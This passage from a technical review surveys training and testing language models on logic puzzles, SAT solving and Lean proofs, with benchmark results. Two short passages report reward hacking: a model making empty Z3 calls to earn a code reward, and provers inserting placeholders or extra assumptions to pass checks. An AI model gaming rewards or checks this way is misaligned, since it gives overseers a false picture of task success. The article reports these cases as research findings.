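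The table shows results, in percent, for Qwen3.5-9B on 525 new SAT-Bench puzzles. Figures for the trained models are averages over three runs. "General tool use" is training in the style of ReTool, with rewards for format, correctness and working code but no incentive to use a logic solver.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Right answers | Encodings equivalent to the correct formula |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.1 | – |
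| After warm-up | 70.0 | – |
| After warm-up and reinforcement learning | 97.2 | 94.0 |
| General tool use | 83.5 | – |
| SAT-RL without warm-up | 54.9 | 48.1 |
| SAT-RL without the equivalence reward | 91.2 | 80.6 |
| SAT-RL without a randomly assigned solver | 97.0 | 93.9 |

The starting score of 14.1% is far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, mainly because fewer than a fifth of the answers were in the required format. Part of the initial gain therefore came from learning the format. The rise from 70.0% to 97.2% is better evidence that reinforcement learning improved the model's use of solvers.

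Without the warm-up, accuracy was about the same as guessing. A likely reason is that a model that almost never writes a correct encoding gives reinforcement learning very few successes to learn from.

When Sun and Meel removed the equivalence reward, the model began to make empty solver calls. One such program only imported Z3 and printed "z3 imported", which earned the 0.1 reward for working code. With the equivalence reward, a right answer earns 2.2 with a correct encoding and 1.2 with an empty call. Without it, both earn 1.2, so the model gains no reward from writing the encoding if it can find the answer another way. Accuracy fell by only 6 points, so a developer who watched accuracy alone could have missed the problem.

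Assigning solvers at random made almost no difference on SAT-Bench. But without it, the model sent over 99% of its calls to Z3 and scored 52.7% instead of 59.9% on Enigmata, a separate collection of 1,901 puzzles. The untrained model scored 33.9% on Enigmata, and the model with general tool use scored 47.9%. SAT-RL raised accuracy from 15.0% to 100% on code-breaking puzzles, but only from 42.7% to 53.4% on grid puzzles. Enigmata partly overlaps with the model's warm-up, which also includes Sudoku and magic squares. On AIME 2025, the trained model got 212 of 240 attempts right, compared with 208 before training.

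Training on SAT-Bench took about 24 hours on eight L40S GPUs. Two passes over the puzzles, with eight attempts at each puzzle per pass, make 25,200 attempts, most of which would include at least one solver run. A laboratory can afford this, but the correct formulas are harder to obtain. SAT-Bench has them because its puzzles were made from formulas, but a timetable or a contract doesn't come with one.

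### Right answers from wrong encodings

If the correct formula is unavailable, the developer can reward translations that lead to the right answer. Vishwanadha, Ghosal and Aditya (2025), in *LOGICPO*, use this test in a relative of reinforcement learning that takes less compute. They had language models write 30 translations of each of about 1,000 FOLIO problems and ran Prover9 on them. A translation is preferred if the prover's result matches the known label, and rejected if it doesn't or if the translation fails to run. The model then trains on 10,000 pairs of preferred and rejected translations, with no further prover runs. Their best model, with 14 billion weights, produced 6% more logically correct translations than GPT-4 and 8% fewer syntax errors.

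One of their examples shows the weakness of the test. The premises of a problem about the SAT, the American college admission test, include a sentence about the original test not being aligned with school curricula. The preferred translation turns this sentence into a formula meaning that everything is an SAT test and is not aligned. The prover returns "true" for the conclusion, which matches the label, so training makes this mistranslation more likely. With only three labels, some wrong translations will match by luck.

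*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies this problem in general. If a verifier accepts some wrong answers, training can produce more and more of them, so the average reward rises while true accuracy falls. The paper proves that even a complete record of training may not be enough to determine how often the model is right, because the record contains only the verifier's judgments. It proposes having an independent source check a sample of the answers and using those checks to correct the training.

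Some researchers reward each step instead. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), the model writes each step in a structured form that a prover can check, and each check gives a reward. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) trains a model to construct a proof, including intermediate conclusions, that a program can verify. Feedback on steps narrows down where an attempt went wrong, but a prover can still accept a step that follows from a mistranslated premise.

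### Proof checkers as a source of reward

Proof checkers avoid much of this problem when the theorem is already in formal notation, because the model only has to write a proof and doesn't have to translate anything. This kind of training has therefore been most successful in mathematics.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which learned by reinforcement learning to write proofs in Lean. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score.

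ByteDance Seed's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) uses a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the completed proof and −1 otherwise. The training set excluded problems that the model could already prove easily or could not prove under any prompt, because both kinds would mostly produce groups of attempts with equal rewards. Over more than 1,000 training steps, the share of training problems that the model proved rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The finished system also uses a model that proves theorems in ordinary language and another that breaks proofs into smaller parts. It solved 88% of PutnamBench, a collection of problems from an American university competition.

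Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5*, from July 2026, solved 587 of PutnamBench's 672 problems after similar training. It cost about $4 per problem, while Mistral estimates that Seed-Prover 1.5 cost at least $300 per problem.

By late 2026, general-purpose models had overtaken these specialised provers. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) used such models without further training, in a simple loop where the model edits a proof, Lean returns errors, and the model tries again. GPT-5.5 solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems this way. According to a leaderboard cited in *Numina Fuse* (2026), five other systems had reported solving all 672 by the end of September. On FATE-X, a harder set of 100 algebra problems, the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 in the loop, compared with 34 for Leanstral 1.5. A developer who can afford a strong general model may therefore not need to train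 a separate prover.

A checker's reward is more reliable than a match between final answers, but a model can still get it without proving the intended theorem. It can leave a placeholder in an unfinished proof or add an assumption that makes the theorem easy. Leanstral's training and the h1 loop both use versions of a tool called SafeVerify to detect such tricks. The formal statement can also be wrong. Moalla and colleagues found that their system could disprove a published formal version of the Poincaré conjecture because it lacked a hypothesis, although mathematicians proved the actual conjecture long ago. Lean itself has had a soundness bug, and the Xena mathematics blog's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run several tests before trusting AI-written Lean code.

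### Verification during the reasoning

In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea outside mathematics by having the model check each step of its reasoning. The model writes a step in words, then a short program that tests it, often with Z3, and receives the result before writing the next step. In one example, Alice scores higher than Bob and Charlie, and Diana scores higher than Charlie. Reasoning in words led to the conclusion that Diana scores higher than Bob, which doesn't follow, and the formal check caught the error.

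They began by formalising the steps of existing reasoning texts. Even in texts that reached the right answer, the checks disproved 39.3% of the steps. This figure probably overstates the error rate, since some steps will have been formalised incorrectly.

Training again has two stages, a warm-up and reinforcement learning. The warm-up uses about 14,000 texts to which a stronger model added formal checks. Before the warm-up, a program ran every check, and the researchers discarded those whose results did not fit the text. Reinforcement learning uses GRPO on about 3,500 harder problems, with eight attempts per problem and at most four rounds of checking per attempt. The table gives average scores over six tests of logic, mathematics and general science.

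| Qwen2.5-7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 |
| Warm-up, words only | 36.3 |
| Warm-up and reinforcement learning, words only | 37.0 |
| Warm-up with formal checks | 49.8 |
| Warm-up and reinforcement learning with formal checks | 51.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with formal checks, no warm-up | 42.7 |

Formal checks helped a great deal, but most of the gain came from the supervised warm-up. Reinforcement learning added only another 2.1 points, far less than in SAT-RL. One possible reason is that the reward depends on the final answer, the format and the number of tool calls, but not on whether a step passed its check. A check therefore affects the reward only if it changes the final answer.

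The paper's headline gain of 10.4% is over the best comparable system that reasons only in words. SimpleTIR, a model trained to use Python for general calculation, averaged 49.4, so the model with formal checks leads it by about 5%. On AIME 2024, SimpleTIR scored 41.0, while the model with formal checks scored only 20.8.

Requiring formal checks can also lower a model's accuracy. Cao and colleagues at first required a formal verdict after every step. Asked for the smallest perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, the model wrote a muddled Z3 program instead of trying small cubes. Z3 returned "disproved", but the model explained the result away and answered 81, which is not a cube. The right answer is 27, or 8 + 9 + 10. Cao and colleagues then let the model calculate directly and use formal checks only where they helped, which improved its mathematics scores.

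### The solver call remains in every query

All these methods train the model to work with a solver, interpreter or checker, and the finished model still calls it. The average number of tool calls per problem fell during training from about 15 to 10 in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, and from 2.3 to 1.9 in the system that checks its own steps. ReTool's responses became 40% shorter because code replaced long calculations in words, but by the end of training almost 98% of its responses contained code.

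A single query can still take a great deal of computation. Mistral AI reports that Leanstral solved 44 PutnamBench problems with a limit of 50,000 tokens per attempt and 587 with a limit of 4 million. In the h1 loop, one successful proof took 95 hours. A SAT-Bench puzzle needs much less computation than these hard theorems, but the operator has to keep the solver available for both.

Reinforcement learning therefore removes the need for a gradient through the solver, but the solver still adds computation to every query. The rewards in SAT-RL encourage the model to keep calling a solver, since an attempt without a working call loses the 0.1 reward for code and the reward of 1 for an equivalent encoding. Sun and Meel do not report how well their trained model reasons without a solver.

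## How far reasoning in the weights can replace a solver

The models in the previous section all still rely on an external tool. Without one, a model has to do the solver's work itself, and a LoCo-LM does that only for rules that the developer knew before training. Given new constraints, a model has to search for the answer, either within the calculation that produces a token or in text that it writes before answering.

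### What one pass can compute

Most language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer calculates a new list of numbers for every token from the lists in the layer below. A layer handles all the tokens at once, so a single pass does a lot of work in parallel. But if one step needs the result of another, the two have to happen in successive layers, and the number of layers doesn't increase for harder questions.

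Some long chains of reasoning fit into few layers because they have shortcuts. Suppose a problem has 64 rules: x1 implies x2, x2 implies x3, and so on until x64 implies x65. Joining neighbouring rules in pairs gives 32 rules, then 16, and after six rounds the single rule that x1 implies x65. Nobody knows a shortcut like this for SAT. A solver's deductions depend on its last guess, and its next guess depends on whether those deductions ended in a contradiction. A network could instead try every assignment in parallel, but 30 variables already have more than a billion possible assignments.

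Writing out the reasoning removes the limit on sequential steps, because each new token comes from another pass that can use all the earlier text. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main proofs. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a single pass is limited in what it can compute, and later that a transformer with written reasoning can decide every problem in P, using a number of tokens that grows only polynomially with the input. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, for example in n² steps for an input of length n. SAT is NP-complete, and most researchers believe it lies outside P, so the theorem does not imply that short reasoning is enough for SAT.

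A model trained to search without a solver still needs extra compute at inference, because it searches by generating reasoning tokens, and each token takes a pass through the model.

### A transformer that solves SAT

Pan and colleagues, a different group from the one behind Logic-LM, also proved that for any limit on the number of variables and clauses, there is a seven-layer transformer that correctly decides every 3-SAT formula (one where each clause has three options) within that limit.

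The transformer writes down a guess, then the deductions that follow from it, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. To choose the next token, it counts how many options in each clause the current assignment has not ruled out. If a clause has none left, the assignment is contradictory. If it has one left, that option must hold. For example, given the clause "not x1, or x2" and a guess that x1 is true, only x2 remains, so the next token can record that x2 is true. The transformer does this count for all clauses in one pass, so adding clauses does not raise the worst-case number of tokens.

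Extra variables lengthen the reasoning. With p variables, the proof allows up to p × 2^(p+1) tokens, or about 42 million for 20 variables. In tests on random formulas with up to 20 variables, no formula needed more than 8p × 2^(0.08p) tokens, which is about 485 for 20 variables. This bound is far lower, but it still grows exponentially. If it held for larger problems, it would be about 205,000 tokens at 100 variables and 105 million at 200. Solvers also slow down exponentially on random formulas, but one step of a solver takes far less computation than one pass through a language model.

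The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them. Pan and colleagues first built the weights directly from a program, and the model solved every test formula. They then trained ordinary small transformers, with 70 million and 160 million weights, on sets of 500,000 worked solutions. The formulas had 6 to 10 variables in some sets and 11 to 15 in others.

The trained models gave the right verdict more than 99% of the time on new formulas of the same size as those in training, even when a different method had generated the formulas. Their complete reasoning was correct in 86% to 99% of cases. Accuracy fell drastically when formulas had more variables than those in training. The models had learned a procedure for formulas of a certain size, whereas a SAT solver runs the same program for any number of variables.

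The construction's fixed weights also work only up to a set formula size, because a transformer's arithmetic only approximates the exact count of remaining options, and the errors become too large on bigger formulas. Still, the trained models were tiny by current standards and were trained on a narrow range of formula sizes. A larger model with more varied training might generalise further.

### LoGiPT: imitating a solver's steps

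Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models can be Logical Solvers*, also trained a model, LoGiPT, on solver steps, but started from problems in ordinary language. They changed the source code of a solver called Pyke, which normally outputs only its answer, so that it also outputs every rule it applies and every new fact it derives. They then turned this output into training examples.

In one example, Dave is blue, furry and white. The rules are that all furry people are quiet, all blue and quiet people are green, and all green and white people are nice. The solver derives in turn that Dave is quiet, green and nice. LoGiPT learns to write out such steps and list all the facts that follow. It then checks the statement in question, "Dave is not green", against the list and answers that the statement is false.

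The solver runs only while the developers prepare the training data, so at inference no parser can reject a faulty encoding. Such rejections had been a serious problem for small models. Before this training, CodeLlama-13B, an open model with 13 billion weights, wrote runnable encodings for only 0.33% of ProofWriter problems. After training, as LoGiPT, it answered 89.5% correctly, about 10 points more than GPT-4 with Logic-LM's solver and 21 more than GPT-4 with chain of thought. On PrOntoQA, the best version of LoGiPT scored 96.4%, well ahead of Logic-LM but slightly behind GPT-4 with chain of thought.

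The ProofWriter problems used for training and testing both went up to five steps of deduction, so the 89.5% is no evidence that LoGiPT can handle longer chains. The results on SAT formulas give some reason to doubt that it can. The ProofWriter task is also easier than SAT in one respect, because the model applies rules until no new facts appear and never has to guess and backtrack. No program checks LoGiPT's steps, so it can misread a sentence or misapply a rule and still produce output that looks like a solver's.

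### Accuracy as puzzles grow

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models solve puzzles as the search gets larger. It used 1,000 generated logic-grid puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house, what each person drinks, and so on. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible arrangements, which is 216 for a 3 × 3 grid and about 10^17 for a 6 × 6 grid, the largest in the collection. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each model solved completely.

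| Model | Under 1,000 arrangements | 1,000 to 1 million | 1 million to 10 billion | Over 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

The first two are reasoning models, trained to write long reasoning before answering. The figures for o1 are slightly high because Lin and colleagues ran it three times and took the best result.

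Making a model bigger helped only on the smaller puzzles. Sampling more answers had a similar limit. When GPT-4o gave 128 answers per puzzle, at least one was right for 69.1% of all puzzles but only 7.0% of the largest. Picking out the right answer would also require already knowing which one it was. A majority vote over 128 answers solved 37.6% of all puzzles and none of the largest.

Longer reasoning helped much more. On average, o1-preview wrote 5,346 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle, about ten times as many as GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues compared this with the number of conflicts, the points at which Z3 reaches a contradiction and has to back up. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview wrote roughly 400 tokens per conflict. At that rate, a puzzle with 20 conflicts would take about 8,000 tokens. Above 30 conflicts, the number of reasoning tokens stopped growing, even though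 the puzzles were still getting harder.

*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the story puzzles that SAT-RL later used for training. Unlike grid puzzles, which always have a solution, these may have contradictory conditions. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model tested, got 97.6% right on puzzles with 4 to 19 clauses, 92.6% with 20 to 30, and 78.0% with 31 to 50.

In the hardest group, o4-mini got 91.1% of the satisfiable puzzles right but only 65.0% of the unsatisfiable ones. One working assignment proves a puzzle satisfiable, but proving it unsatisfiable requires ruling out every assignment. GPT-4o scored 81.1% and 18.9%, which averages to 50%, no better than guessing, because it called most puzzles satisfiable whether they were or not. This bias is common. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), for instance, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct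 called 88.3% of unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable.

A model may give the right answer without sound reasoning. On satisfiable puzzles, o4-mini gave the right verdict 95.0% of the time, but its reasoning contained a valid assignment only 73.2% of the time. The second figure is approximate because GPT-4o judged the reasoning, and its judgments were correct in 93% of the cases that people checked.

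Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, designed a test whose scores this bias cannot inflate. They took unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas and made one small edit to each, such as removing a "not", so that it became satisfiable. A model gets credit only if it classifies both the original and the edited formula correctly. A model that always answered "satisfiable" would classify 50% of the formulas correctly but score zero on this measure, and random guessing would score 25%.

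GPT-5 scored 79% on 3-SAT formulas with 25 variables. It scored 35% on those with 50 variables, and only about a fifth of those runs finished in time. It still did well with 50 variables on 2-SAT, where each clause has two options and fast algorithms exist. Its trouble with 3-SAT therefore seems to come mostly from the search, not from keeping track of many variables. Zhang and colleagues labelled all their formulas, including some with 140 variables, using MiniSat, an ordinary SAT solver.

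### Models in late 2026

Newer models do better on the story puzzles. *SAT-RL* reports 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna on a quarter of the SAT-Bench collection, though neither received the paper's solver training. In 2025, o4-mini averaged 89.4% across the three difficulty groups. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 56.0%, so this ability is not yet standard in cheaper models. These scores measure unaided reasoning only if the models worked without tools, as o4-mini was required to do. Stronger models have come out since and probably score higher.

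An accuracy of 93% means about one wrong answer in fourteen puzzles, even though no puzzle has more than 50 clauses. SAT-RL's own much smaller model reached 97.2% when it could call a solver.

On Enigmata, the broader puzzle collection, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna 70.9%. Both solved every arithmetic puzzle, but only 52.0% and 57.7% of the sequential ones, which include sliding-tile puzzles. The solver-trained model also struggled with the sequential puzzles, solving only 46.0%, so using a solver does not remove the difficulty. Claude Sonnet 5 scored about the same on puzzles labelled hard (73.2%) and easy (72.0%), so the kind of puzzle mattered more than its difficulty label.

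The gap is wider on much larger grid puzzles. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) tests models that write programs in answer set programming (ASP), a notation for search problems that has its own solvers. A 12 × 12 puzzle has around 10^104 arrangements by the formula above. On puzzles of this size, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0% reasoning alone and 100% writing a program for a solver, using about 25,000 tokens either way. On Sudoku puzzles, the three best systems with a solver scored 67% to 74.7%, while unaided models scored 8.3% to 15.0%.

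Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models can probably solve larger grids unaided. But *LLMs as ASP Programmers* also found that unaided models produced fewer tokens on the harder puzzles, where their accuracy collapsed. With a solver, models kept producing more tokens as difficulty rose, and their accuracy held up.

### The case that training for exact logic is wasteful

*Logically Constrained Decoding* (Ma and Hu, 2025) argues that it "seems inefficient" to train language models for fully precise logic when symbolic methods already handle it well. It notes that SAT solvers routinely solve practical problems with millions of variables. The largest formulas in the tests above have 140 variables.

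The test formulas were random and lacked the structure of practical problems, so that comparison needs some care. But a language model would have difficulty even processing a practical problem of that size. Pan and colleagues' formulas take about 17 tokens per variable, so a formula with a million variables and the same ratio of clauses to variables would take up 17 million tokens before any reasoning began. Ordinary software can generate such a formula and pass it to a solver without a language model reading it.

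Ma and Hu also asked ChatGPT-5 for a formal proof about a small pigeonhole problem, in which the pigeons don't all fit into three holes. The model wrote 74 logically sound steps, some of them useless or repetitive. At the 75th, it wrote that it had reached a contradiction and finished the proof, but it had not. A proof checker would have caught the mistake at once, though this is only one example.

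An alternative is to keep a symbolic program running while the model writes. Before each token, the program works out which tokens could lead to a legal step, and the model chooses among those. In one test, nine open models played chess against the engine Stockfish. Without the program, the models attempted an illegal move in 897 of 900 games. With it, they made no illegal moves in another 900 games, but lost 898 and drew two. The program guaranteed that every move was legal, but the models still had to find good ones. Running the program also adds computation at inference, before each token rather than in a solver call.

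*Position* (2026) takes the stricter view that only deterministic methods, or systems that delegate to a symbolic solver, can certify that an answer satisfies its constraints. This matters less when a problem has a solution, because an assignment is equally easy to check whether a solver or a language model found it. The argument is stronger when no solution exists, because confirming that takes a proof. Unaided models have also often done worst on unsatisfiable puzzles.

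### The case that most questions need no solver

The opposing view is that few of the questions people ask involve 50 interacting constraints. If a model can reliably reason through the rest, using a solver for them adds a component to maintain and a risk of mistranslating the question into the solver's input.

The best evidence on how far reasoning in the weights can replace a solver comes from Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models ...*. They tested four strong models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was tested both reasoning in words and translating the problem once for a solver, with no retries or voting. On ProofWriter, GPT-5 scored 98.60% in words and 98.66% with the solver. On PrOntoQA, all four models scored 100% both ways. On LogicalDeduction, the solver lowered every model's score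 by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points.

The solver never raised a model's average score on the three tests by more than 0.63 points. In 2023, Logic-LM's solver raised GPT-4's accuracy by about 12 points on both ProofWriter and LogicalDeduction. Much of the early evidence for solvers came from these tests, on which current models score close to the maximum without a solver.

The same researchers then generated problems that require longer chains of deduction. Up to five steps, the solver version and reasoning in words were nearly equal, with both above 90% accuracy. The solver version led by about 5 percentage points at 6 to 9 steps, 8 at 10 to 13, and 14 at 14 to 17. On the longest chains, the solver version kept 76.7% of its accuracy on the shortest ones, while reasoning in words kept 62.2%. The solver version lost accuracy because longer problems are harder to translate without inconsistencies.

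The true gap may be larger, because Wang and colleagues tried to remove faulty problems by discarding any on which a language model's answer differed from the solver's. That will also have removed some sound problems that language models get wrong.

Language models can sometimes succeed at long chains of deduction. As of 2026, they find research-level proofs that proof checkers then confirm. A good idea of where to look helps in finding such proofs, but solving a SAT formula with no helpful structure takes fast, exhaustive search.

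The two views therefore conflict less than they seem. A solver adds little accuracy on a question that needs three steps of deduction, but a strong model is a poor substitute for a solver on a timetable with thousands of constraints. In between, the choice depends partly on price. With a solver, open models of 14 to 32 billion weights came close to GPT-5 on the three standard tests, because they only had to translate the problems into logic. An operator might therefore attach a solver to a small model even where a large model could manage alone. This works only if the small model can write valid logic. The versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 8 billion weights kept working through the problems in words, and almost none of their encodings ran.
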